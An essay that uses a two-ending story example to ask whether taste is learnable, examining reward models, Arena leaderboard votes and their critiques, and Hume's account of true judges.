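# Is there a fact of the matter for AI to learn in matters of taste?

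## The question and the terms it needs

Companies now train AI systems to write fiction, design posters and grade essays. Most of this work has no answer key, so the people who run the training have to decide what to aim for, and they usually rely on human judgment. Value learning means training a system to act on what people value, inferred from their choices, ratings or words. In matters of taste, it raises an old question from aesthetics, the philosophy of beauty and art: when two people disagree about whether a work is good, is either of them right? Philosophers have given several answers since the eighteenth century, and those answers imply different targets for training.

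An invented example helps to keep them apart. A language model writes two endings to the same short story. In the plain one, a woman locks her late father's house and walks to the bus stop. In the ornate one, she does the same things over a long paragraph full of evening light and comparisons to the sea. A hundred ordinary readers, not chosen for skill, read both endings, and 55 vote for the plain one and 45 for the ornate one. What should the model learn from this?

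If 55 of 100 readers prefer the plainer of two endings, the result has several possible interpretations. One is that the model should write plainer endings. Another is that the endings are about equally good and the choice hardly matters. Perhaps readers come in two kinds, and the model should find out which kind it is writing for. Perhaps either the 45 or the 55 missed something. There may also be nothing to learn, since a fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 55 times in about 18% of trials. A larger poll in which 5,500 of 10,000 readers preferred the plain ending would rule out chance, but all the other interpretations would still be possible.

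### Tasks with an answer, and "research taste"

A checkable task is one whose answer a program or a proof can show to be right or wrong. If 55 of 100 programmers expect the first of two list-sorting programs to work and it fails its tests, the majority was wrong. Software can also check each step of a mathematical proof. *StoryAlign* (2026), a paper on training models to judge fiction, credits much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming to training on this kind of correct-or-incorrect signal, but stories have no standard solution to check against.

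But the boundary doesn't run neatly between subjects. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training from human choices, gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the first letters, but not whether the poem is any good. In the essay *AI working within norms, AI working on norms*, andreiski argues that mathematics has an uncheckable part too, because there are far too many true statements to prove, most of them are dull, and a proof checker won't pick out the interesting ones.

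AI researchers also use "taste" in a different sense. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. They tested the experimental part. A model proposed experiments on a fixed problem, a separate coding agent ran them, and the final solution was scored on test data the model had never seen. They measured taste by how little computing a model needed to match the best human expert on the task, so the result did not depend on whether anyone liked the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model they tried, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

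Some tests of research taste look almost exactly like the two endings. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model gets a research goal and two candidate ideas and has to pick the better one. But "better" means a higher score on a benchmark, so running both ideas shows which answer is right.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is harder to place. Tong and colleagues built about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and trained models to pick the paper in each pair that had more citations. Their 30-billion-parameter model got 82.7% of test pairs right. They appeal to Hume and Kant for the idea that taste is more than private liking, and they treat citations as the verdict of a community. Citation counts can be checked, but they reflect other scientists' choices, so even if a model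 predicted them perfectly, someone could still ask whether the most-cited paper was the better one. Similarly, a model could learn to predict which of the endings would sell more copies, and sales figures would show whether it had succeeded. The question of taste is which paper or ending is better, and it would remain even if all such predictions were correct.

### How votes become a training signal

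The standard method for tasks without an answer key starts with preference data, records of which of two or more outputs people chose. A person sees a request and two responses and picks one. Some interfaces allow a tie, and some ask for the strength of the preference on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce the answer to one "chosen" and one "rejected" response. Lambert stresses that "chosen" means better than the alternative shown, so both responses may be bad. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these records are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, because people choose under particular instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry, and two reasonable people may choose differently.

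The next step turns choices into scores. Most developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each text a score *r*. The chance that a reader prefers text A to text B is then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a gap of about 2.2 points gives 90%. For the two endings, a 55% chance corresponds to a gap of the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.20 points.

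Nobody can collect votes on every text that a model might write, so developers train a second model to supply the scores. This is the reward model. It is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course based on the textbook, sets out how the training goes. The reward model scores both responses in a recorded pair. The formula converts the gap between the scores into a probability that the chosen response wins. The training then adjusts the model to reduce the "loss", which is minus the logarithm of that probability:

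$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen beats rejected})$$

The loss is large when the reward model scored the rejected response much higher than the one the person chose. If the 100 votes on the endings are entered as 100 records, the total loss is lowest at a gap of 0.20. In practice, most records concern different texts, and the reward model is meant to learn patterns from them (say, that long comparisons slightly lower an ending's score) and apply them to endings nobody has voted on.

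In the last step the scores steer the model that does the writing. It produces a response, the reward model scores it, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, so that the quantity to maximize is

$$\text{average score} - \beta \times \text{drift}$$

where β sets how much the drift counts. (Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) There is also a simpler route, which Lambert calls rejection sampling: generate many responses, keep the ones with the best scores and train on those.

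Suppose the model could write only these two endings and began by writing each half the time. Under the best trade-off between score and drift, the odds of the plain ending are then *e* to the power 0.20/β. With β at 1, the model writes the plain ending 55% of the time, matching the readers' vote. With β at 0.1 it does so 88% of the time, and with β at 0.05 about 98%. So a slight majority among readers can lead the model to write the same ending almost every time, depending on β, which engineers choose without a vote from readers.

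### What the formula takes for granted

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every text has one hidden score, which stays the same whoever is reading and whichever text it is compared with. That one number has to cover rhythm, clarity and emotional force. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the formula does not allow for ties. The model also implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. Real choices sometimes form a circle instead, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes to different qualities deciding different comparisons. A reader might choose ending A over B for its clarity, B over C for its imagery, and C over A because C is funny.

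Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding ten points to every text's score would leave the formula's predicted votes unchanged. A higher score for one ending therefore means that readers would tend to choose it over a lower-scoring one, not that it is good. The score also isn't the probability that a response is correct, a misreading that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) specifically rules out.

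Pooling also loses information. A gap of 0.20 could equally come from a hundred readers who are each nearly undecided or from a hundred who are each quite certain but split 55 to 45. Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation that worked in early systems and stayed in use.

This training works whether or not there is a fact about which ending is better. It would also produce scores for colours if it were given votes on people's favourite colours. Whether the scores track anything beyond the votes is a philosophical question.

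### The puzzle of taste

Most people hold conflicting views on that question. They agree with the proverb that there is no disputing about taste, but they also think some works are plainly better than others, and they argue about films and look up reviews. The proverb comes to mind most easily in cases like a 55–45 split between two competent endings. If the ornate ending were replaced with a page from a washing-machine manual, hardly anyone would call the choice a matter of taste. David Hume made much the same point in 1757 about anyone who would rank the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal.

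Philosophers have recently tried to find out how many people hold both beliefs. Cova, Olivola and colleagues, in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum*, surveyed 2,392 people in 19 countries. Participants described something they found very beautiful, imagined someone who disagreed, and said who was correct. Only 7% said that one person was correct and the other was not. The rest said that both were correct, or that it made no sense to talk about correctness. Cova and colleagues concluded that philosophers should stop assuming that people believe their judgments of beauty hold for everyone.

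Contesi, Terrone and colleagues, in *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test*, reply that the survey tested and confirmed only half of the puzzle. They take the clash to be between what people say about taste in general and what they do when they disagree about a particular work. They cite the philosopher Noël Carroll, who wrote that people in such disputes "behave as though they think that there is a fact of the matter". They also note that the share answering "one of you is correct" rose in later experiments in the same paper, once the wording no longer nudged people towards a subjective answer.

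The reply seems right about what the survey measured, but it doesn't document the behaviour itself. *De gustibus est disputandum*, by Bonard, Cova and Humbert-Droz, offers closer evidence. It asked a representative sample of 241 Americans whether they had ever said or thought that one person had better taste than another, and 93% had. That figure overstates the case for a shared standard, because when those people were asked what "good taste" meant, a quarter of them said, more or less, liking the things they like. Someone who means only that can easily accept the proverb. But about another quarter described an ability to tell good art from bad. Some people combined the two ideas, like the respondent who praised friends for disliking "something I know (sort of objectively) is not that good".

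### Four things "a fact of the matter" might mean

Carroll's phrase could mean several things, and people who argue about taste often have different meanings in mind. One example is the claim that the plain ending is better.

- It might state a fact that is independent of anyone's response, as the height of a mountain is. The ending would be better even if every reader preferred the other one. A learner would look for whatever in the text makes it better, and would treat votes as readings from an instrument that can be off.
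- It might state a fact that the responses of certain judges fix: experienced critics, perhaps, or readers with more time and knowledge than real ones have. Philosophers call a property of this kind response-dependent. A learner would look for those judges, or work out what they would say, and might give the other readers' votes no weight at all.
- It might be true for one reader and false for another, with neither of them making a mistake. A learner would look for the standard that each reader brings, and would expect to give different readers different answers.
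- It might be neither true nor false, because a person who says it is voicing a liking or urging it on others. A learner would look for people's reactions themselves, since there would be nothing further for those reactions to get right.

Whether there is a fact of the matter is a separate question from whether a machine could learn it. A fact that didn't depend on anyone's response might affect people's choices so little that no number of votes would reveal it. Even if there is no truth about the endings, a model can still learn to predict very well who will like which. The reward model's gap of 0.20 is compatible with all four readings.

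## Learning from the votes of actual people

The most direct answer is that a model should learn what people choose. If 55 of 100 readers pick the plain ending, the model should favour plain endings, and anyone who doubts the result can ask more readers.

There are good reasons to learn from votes. Votes record responses people have actually given, while a developer who aims at what readers would think if they knew more has to guess, and two developers may guess differently with no obvious way to settle it. Counting votes also avoids having someone at the company pick the readers whose opinions count for more, probably by their own taste. And the voters are more or less the people the product is for. Someone who asks a chatbot for a story ending wants one she will enjoy, and it would be odd to give her another because a professor of literature would prefer it.

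Another argument for learning from votes is equality. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that push-pin, a children's game, is worth as much as music and poetry if it gives as much pleasure. On that view, a critic's enjoyment counts no more than anyone else's. LMArena, the company that runs the best-known public vote on AI models, made a similar argument in a June 2025 welcome post. It called human preferences "subjective, diverse, and complex" and concluded that everyone should be able to contribute to AI progress.

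If this view is right, learning taste is a statistical problem. The system should gather votes from people like its future users, on the kind of text it will write, until chance errors are small. A voter could misread or misclick, but a reader who understood both endings and preferred one couldn't be wrong about which was better for the model to write.

### How Arena collects votes

The largest public test of the idea is Arena, a website where anyone can compare AI models for free. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, was later called LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026.

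A visitor types a request and gets two answers, labelled A and B, from models the site has picked. The visitor then presses one of four buttons to choose A, choose B, declare a tie or reject both, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). The models' names appear only after the vote, so a company's reputation can't sway it. Voters also don't see how popular an answer was with other people, which is known to influence verdicts. According to Arena, about 70% of each month's prompts are new, so developers can't prepare for them.

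Arena reported in June 2026 that it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put its annualized revenue at $100 million, which comes from selling evaluations to AI labs and other companies. Some of these customers are firms whose models Arena ranks, though its chief executive told the Latent Space podcast that nobody can pay to have a model added to the public leaderboard or removed from it.

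Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and publishes the scores on the scale used for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The two endings, at 55 to 45, would be about 35 points apart. The leading AI models are closer together than that. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, and that the models in seventh to tenth place had between 1503 and 1501. Leaving ties aside, voters would pick the first model over the tenth about 54% of the time. Because such gaps can fall within the margin of error, Arena gives each model a range of possible ranks as well as a single rank.

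Every vote counts equally, so someone who votes a hundred times has far more influence than someone who votes once, and the many chatbot users who never visit the site have none.

### The correction for style

In 2024, some small models ranked surprisingly high. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, traced part of this to presentation. They added four quantities to the Bradley–Terry fit: the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold type and lists. They measured the length difference relative to the combined length, so 20 extra words count for more between two short answers than between two long ones. The fit then gives each feature its own score, and a model's adjusted score estimates how it would do against a rival whose answers matched its own in length and formatting.

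With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. But according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, LMArena made the uncorrected ranking the default for its new search leaderboard in late August 2025, after noticing that style affected search votes differently.

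Li and colleagues concede that longer answers may be better, for example because they show their reasoning, in which case the correction removes some quality along with the padding. They also write that what counts as a confounder (an outside factor that distorts a result) is partly a matter of interpretation. This matters a great deal for taste, because voters chose the longer answers and Arena's staff decided that length was a distraction rather than a reason for the choice. That decision is easy to defend when someone has asked for a fact. But the length of the ornate ending is part of what its readers liked or disliked, so a score corrected for length would describe a comparison that none of them made.

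### What a single score leaves out

Suppose no correction is needed and all 100 readers of the two endings voted sincerely and carefully. The plain ending's fitted score is 0.20 higher, so a system that simply maximizes that score will still give the plain ending to everyone, including the 45 who voted against it.

The votes don't record how strongly each reader prefers an ending. If the 55 would enjoy the plain ending one point more than the ornate one, on some common scale, and the 45 would enjoy the ornate ending five points more than the plain one, then choosing the plain ending for everyone gains the first group 55 points and loses the second group 225. The ornate ending would be better by 170 points overall, and giving each reader her favourite would be better still. If the strengths were reversed, the plain ending would be much better overall, but the vote would still be 55 to 45.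 Bentham's argument was about amounts of pleasure, so it doesn't support counting votes when the amounts differ.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example with more at stake. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' votes. Most of the customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves the majority a little reading, but poorer students miss information they need to pay for college.

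Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the data leave out whatever made people choose differently, no method can always work out which outputs are worth more to people on average, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. They also show that ordinary preference learning puts the outputs in the right order if people's individual departures from the average follow the same pattern for every output and aren't too strangely distributed. The order can be wrong when some outputs divide people more than others do, which seems likely with fiction.

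Developers could ask voters how strongly they feel, although readers may differ in what they mean by "strongly" or "slightly". They could also record who cast each vote and fit a reward model to each person, so that the system could write each of the two endings for the readers who prefer it. They would then have to give up the idea of one ranking for everyone.

### How the voting rule picks the winner

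With two endings, the majority's choice always gets the higher score, but with three it may not. Suppose 51 readers rank three endings A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. Every reader votes on every pair.

| Pair | Actual votes | Share the Bradley–Terry fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51 to 49 | 33% for A |
| A against C | 51 to 49 | 69% for A |
| B against C | 100 to 0 | 82% for B |

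Suppose 100 people vote on each pair of three options, A, B and C. A majority prefers A to each of the others, by 51 votes to 49. But B gets 49 votes against A and all 100 against C, so it has 149 votes in total, compared with 102 for A and 49 for C. The Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, about 0.71 points above A, with C about 0.80 points below A.

This happens because the loss is lowest when each ending's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so the ending with the most wins gets the highest score. Since each ending has only one score, the formula can match B's 149 wins only by predicting that B beats A 67% of the time, even though B lost to A.

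Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens in general. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't shown to the reward model, and the voter's identity is a typical example. With hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks outputs by their average share of the vote against all the alternatives, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, an even spread of pairs and a model that can give any output any score. Real datasets are patchier, so the method tends towards this ranking but won't always match it exactly.

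B is not obviously the wrong choice. Nobody ranks it last, while 49 readers rank A last, so B may be the ending that the fewest people would mind. Still, the Borda count fits badly with the idea that votes simply reveal which ending is better, because the winner depends on which other endings the developer shows people. If the developer leaves out C, A beats B by 51 to 49, even though everyone prefers B to C.

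The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the 51 readers who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, B's total falls from 149 to 98, C's rises to 100, and A wins with 102. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this gives the people who supply preference data an incentive to misreport their preferences. Many of them may not bother, since a paid rater usually has little stake in the model's later behaviour, but an advertiser or a political group might have more.

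Someone who wants a model to learn what people prefer still has to choose a rule for combining preferences, because the votes don't determine which rule to use. Developers who use the standard formula have in effect chosen the Borda count, perhaps without meaning to.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model give each output a range of scores instead of a single number. The range would be narrow for an ending that everyone quite likes and wide for one that people love or hate. They tested this on a dataset in which half of the votes were for the more helpful answer and half for the less harmful one, without labeling which were which. The scores reflected the conflict. In one version of the method, the output accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness votes, but 53% when it was trained on both kinds.

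They then scored each answer by the bottom of its range, so an answer had to do reasonably well by both standards. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The best cautious version did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower (66.2% against 68.2%).

That caution makes sense when a bad answer can hurt someone. In fiction, it would steer the model away from any ending that a minority strongly disliked, and readers would probably get a lot of inoffensive endings. The ranges can show where readers disagree, but a developer still has to decide whom to write for. The method also can't recover how strongly people felt, because it learns from the same comparisons, which didn't record that.

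### Training a model to win votes

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and a version of the model reached second place on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled because the model they tried didn't seem that good. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, one likely explanation was that the leaderboard version was slightly different and had been "optimized for conversationality". The data company Surge AI published that version's response to "what time is it?" The response went through several bulleted options, with bold type and emojis, but didn't answer the question.

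In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human preference. They released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and added the public version of the model to the site. The Decoder reported that this version did significantly worse.

The evidence doesn't quite show that Meta fooled the voters, because the disappointed users were trying a different model from the one that had won the votes. If votes settle what is good, the customized Maverick was the better model, and Meta's only fault was releasing the other one. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd after reading about the customized model's answer to "what time is it?" must be relying on some standard other than the vote.

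Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a broader critique, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which examined 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could withdraw scores they didn't like. If a company tests 27 equally good variants, some will by chance score higher than they deserve, and the company can publish the highest score.

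Singh and colleagues also found that some companies received much more of the voters' data than others. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) shared less than a third. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The site had also retired 205 models but officially listed only 47 of them. Retiring a model changes the opponents that the others face, and this can change their order, just as leaving out ending C did. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

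LMArena disputed much of the critique in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It wrote that the reported 100-point gain from private testing came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of noise. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the training experiment didn't measure human votes, because it used ArenaHard, where a language model grades answers to 500 fixed prompts. It added that any company could test variants if the site had room, and that it had helped Cohere test nine that year.

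LMArena has the better argument about luck, because fresh votes do remove its effect. (Eleven points is still more than the seven that separated first place from second in November 2026.) But a company with 27 variants can also pick the one whose manner appeals most to voters, and fresh votes won't remove that advantage. LMArena doesn't think they should, and told critics that if testing helps models fit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, thought LMArena's first reply had skipped over the cherry-picking. He wanted a footnote on each top model giving the number of variants its maker had tried.

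Arena has since changed some of its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy of April 2026, requires a company that gets a score before release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena takes the model down if it turns out to be different. A score based on anonymous testing counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and retired models go on a public list. Companies may still test several anonymous variants, and only they see the results, although Singh and colleagues had asked above all for every score to be published permanently. In LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the company promised to share all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, but it now speaks of releasing "a fraction" of its data.

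Since July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*, Arena has offered evaluations that need no new votes, because reward models trained on millions of past votes do the ranking. These evaluations are cheaper and faster, but they lack the main attraction of votes, which is that actual people judge the actual texts.

### When voters get the facts wrong

Surge AI criticizes the voters themselves. It sells expert judgments to AI developers, so it has a commercial reason to discredit free votes. It re-graded 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the voter had preferred an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan (about 64 square inches) as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one (117 square inches). In another, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. Surge AI blames haste, saying that people skim for two seconds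 and pick whatever is longer and better formatted.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the platform to researchers, had reported that its votes agreed well with those of expert raters, but they too had an interest in the result. The 52% is also hard to interpret. Leaving ties aside, it means that Surge AI's graders agreed with the voters in this sample about as often as they would have by chance. This could be because the voters were careless, because the sample contained unusually close calls, or because the graders cared about accuracy and the voters about tone. Surge AI also complains that Arena has no quality control, but since September 2025 Arena has discarded the votes of users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

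The cake pan is stronger evidence than the percentage. A person who asks about pan sizes presumably wants a cake that fits, so this voter chose badly given what she wanted, and nobody has to appeal to a higher standard of taste to say so. In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with fact-checking, for which it had labelled more than 2 million claims. Factual accuracy gets a weight of 25% by default. Users have to switch this ranking on themselves, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*.

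Fact-checking can't show which of the two endings is better, because neither makes a claim that anyone could look up. If Surge AI's graders preferred the ornate one, the 55 readers who chose the plain one could reply that this was just one more opinion. The graders would then have to explain why their opinion should count for more.

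## Hume's answer: the joint verdict of good critics

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume tried to explain how one person's opinion of a work could count for more than another's, even if beauty is not a fact like height or weight. He concluded that the shared verdict of good critics sets the standard. He wrote the essay in some haste. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he had withdrawn two essays, on suicide and on the immortality of the soul, from a planned book, and the publisher told him the rest was too short to print.

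Hume begins with the case against any standard of taste. A belief can be wrong because it is about something beyond itself. If a thousand people hold different beliefs about the height of a mountain, at most one of them is right. But a feeling doesn't describe anything, so a thousand readers can feel differently about a poem without any of them being mistaken. On this view, beauty is a feeling the poem produces in a reader, not a quality of the poem, and readers shouldn't correct one another.

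Hume agrees that beauty is a feeling, but he thinks it is absurd to conclude that all tastes are equal in cases like that of Ogilby and Milton. Calling the two poets equals, he wrote, is like maintaining that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

Hume responds by asking what causes the feelings. He thinks human minds are alike enough that certain features of a work naturally tend to please and others to displease. His evidence is Homer, who pleased people in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later, despite all the changes in government, religion and language. When a reader doesn't respond to such a work, the cause may be a defect in the reader. Hume compares this to a man with a fever, who can't judge flavours, or one with jaundice, who can't judge colours. For Hume, the standard of taste is the response of people free of such defects, whom he calls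 true judges.

This is close to the view that certain judges' responses fix the facts about beauty. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume holds that verdicts of taste are feelings, so they are neither true nor false. Someone who prefers Ogilby to Milton has a worse response than someone who prefers Milton, but hasn't said anything false. The facts in Hume's account are about critics, such as whether one of them is biased or inattentive, and people can investigate those in the ordinary way.

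### What makes a good critic

Hume lists five qualities:

- **Delicacy** is the ability to notice small qualities in a work, even when they are mixed with many others, and to feel pleasure or displeasure at them.
- **Practice** means long experience of the particular art. It includes going over the same work more than once, because a first reading involves a "flutter or hurry of thought" that hides how the parts are related.
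- **Comparison** means knowing works of many kinds and degrees of merit. A person who has heard only crude ballads can't tell that they are crude.
- **Freedom from prejudice** means setting aside friendship or enmity with the author, and taking up the point of view of the audience the work was meant for.
- **Good sense** is the ability to grasp how the parts fit together, whether the characters behave plausibly and whether the work achieves its purpose.

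Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza taste wine from a cask that everyone expects to be excellent. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everybody laughs at them. Then someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The key proves that the kinsmen had detected something real, but not that a hint of iron makes wine worse. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, a defence of the logic of Hume's essay, points out this gap and argues that Hume fills it with the rules of art, which are generalizations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages. To win over a doubter, a critic illustrates a rule with examples where the doubter feels its effect for himself, then shows that the same rule applies to the disputed work, where the doubter felt nothing.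 If the doubter accepts both steps, he has to admit that he missed something.

Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery in London arguing over two paintings by Caravaggio. One points out that a disciple's receding hand in *The Supper at Emmaus* is too large. If the other visitor hadn't noticed this, but agrees that bad proportions are a fault in this kind of painting, that is some evidence that the first has more delicate taste. It isn't proof, because rules of art have exceptions, and nobody would object to such a hand in a cubist painting.

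The same method could apply to the two endings. Suppose the ornate ending describes the sea as flat calm in one comparison and stormy in the next, for no purpose. A reader who voted for this ending without noticing the muddle, but who dislikes muddled imagery in other stories, has a reason to reconsider. The muddle doesn't show that a reader who noticed it and still liked the ending was wrong.

Each of the kinsmen also missed the flavour that the other one found. Shelley (1994), in *Hume's Double Standard of Taste*, observes that Hume changed the story here. In Cervantes the two men simply name the flavours, while in Hume each of them implies that the wine would be good without the one flavour he noticed, so each is partly wrong. Shelley infers that true judges must be ideals that no living person matches, since even tasters as good as these can miss something. Other scholars, including Windsor,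 think that Hume needs judges whom people can actually find. (Whether imaginary judges could set the standard is the subject of the next section.)

The story also shows that averaging verdicts can mislead. Suppose each kinsman starts from ten points and takes one off for the flaw he noticed. Both give the wine nine, so the average is nine, but a taster who noticed both flaws would have given it eight. The kinsmen would also have reached eight if they had talked to each other.

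### Disagreements in which nobody is at fault

Even among good critics, Hume expects two kinds of difference that are "entirely blameless on both sides". One comes from temperament and age. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and some people like comedy best while others prefer tragedy. The other comes from the customs of a time and place. Readers find it easier to enjoy characters who live as they do, and need some effort to accept an ancient poem in which princesses fetch water from the spring.

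One of Hume's examples of differences in temperament fits the two endings almost exactly. He wrote that some readers want conciseness, others want "a copious, rich, and harmonious expression", and no standard can decide between them. On this reading, none of the 55 readers who chose the plain ending or the 45 who chose the ornate one was mistaken. But elsewhere in the essay Hume warns of a "florid and superficial" beauty that pleases at first and soon palls. The ornate ending could appeal to a lasting temperament, or it could have only this superficial beauty. One vote on a first reading can't show which, but if the same readers voted again a month later, the result might show whether the ornate ending's supporters had tired of it.

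Hume thinks that differences in temperament and custom affect how much people like a work but don't erase the boundary between good and bad. Mason (2001), in *Moral Prejudice and Aesthetic Deformity*, works out what this requires. Differences in temperament are fairly easy to accommodate, because two judges can agree that *Paradise Lost* and Pope's *The Rape of the Lock* are both beautiful while each has a different favourite. Customs are harder, because Hume admits that some ancient and Italian comedies don't please French or English audiences at all. Mason's solution is that such audiences aren't true judges. An educated person may realize that the comedy isn't to blame for his boredom, and so withhold judgment. A true judge, whom Mason calls "a cultural chameleon", goes further and imagines her way into the original audience until she enjoys the play herself.

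Hume sets one limit. If a poem presents cruelty as admirable, he counts that as a real flaw and refuses to enter into the feelings it is meant to arouse, whatever its first audience felt. Mason defends him by asking whether anyone would think it an achievement to have learned to enjoy what she firmly believes is wrong. This defence works only if one moral standard holds for everyone, which Hume believed but many readers will not.

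So Hume's standard places Milton clearly above Ogilby but allows disagreement about close calls. That seems to describe how people argue about books. It is less useful to an AI developer, because votes on pairs of competent answers are mostly votes on close calls.

### The charge of circularity

The most common objection to Hume's account is that it is circular. Windsor quotes the standard statement of this objection, which the philosopher Peter Kivy gave in 1967. Good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five qualities, and critics with the five qualities turn out to be those who approve good works. If that is all there is to the account, nobody can find the good critics without already knowing which works are good.

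Kivy thought most of the circle could be broken. Good sense and freedom from prejudice show up outside art, for instance in how well someone reasons or whether he favours his friends. He argued that only practice and comparison have to refer to good works. For delicacy of taste, he relied on another essay, in which Hume compares it with delicacy of passion, a tendency to feel the events of one's life very strongly. If the two go together, an observer could identify critics with delicate taste by their general emotional sensitivity.

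Windsor doesn't think emotional sensitivity and delicacy of taste go together. Hume recommended cultivating taste as a remedy for people who feel life's troubles too keenly, which would be odd advice if they already had it. And a person who is easily upset may fail to notice what is on the page. Windsor concludes that only judgments of art can reveal delicacy of taste, so Hume needs some way to identify good works without consulting true judges.

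He finds it in the test of time, the name scholars give to Hume's point about Homer. Works that many nations and ages have admired supply the rules of art. The rules show which critics notice things that others miss. Those critics can then judge works that are too new or too little known to have been tested by time. No one has to know in advance who the true judges are. Practice and comparison cause no trouble either, since they only require knowing many works, including bad ones.

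This removes the logical circle, but it relies heavily on the test of time. Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century to the early twentieth, and many historians credit his recovery to a critic, Roberto Longhi. Windsor replies that Hume only needs the admiration to become durable and general, no matter who starts it. But who starts it does seem to matter somewhat, because if critics influence which works museums hang and schools teach, later admiration is partly an effect of the critics' opinion and can't fully confirm it. Shelley reads Hume as holding that true judges begin the process by which a work comes to be admired everywhere. Homer is a stronger case than Caravaggio, because he kept his readers through several civilizations whose authorities agreed about very little else.

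Kivy raised another problem, an infinite regress. To call someone's sense "good" is to approve of it, so the dispute over works may turn into a dispute over critics. Hume answers that everyone values good sense, a delicate imagination and an unprejudiced mind, even if people argue over who has them. Windsor accepts that these traits can be identified but doubts that everyone agrees they make a better critic. Some dance music, for example, may be best appreciated drunk, and the American art critic Clement Greenberg was famous for judging paintings without first studying them at length.

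### Rules, or critics who may differ

It is also unclear what Hume's standard is. He seems to offer two, the rules of art and the joint verdict of true judges, and scholars have disagreed for decades about how the two are related.

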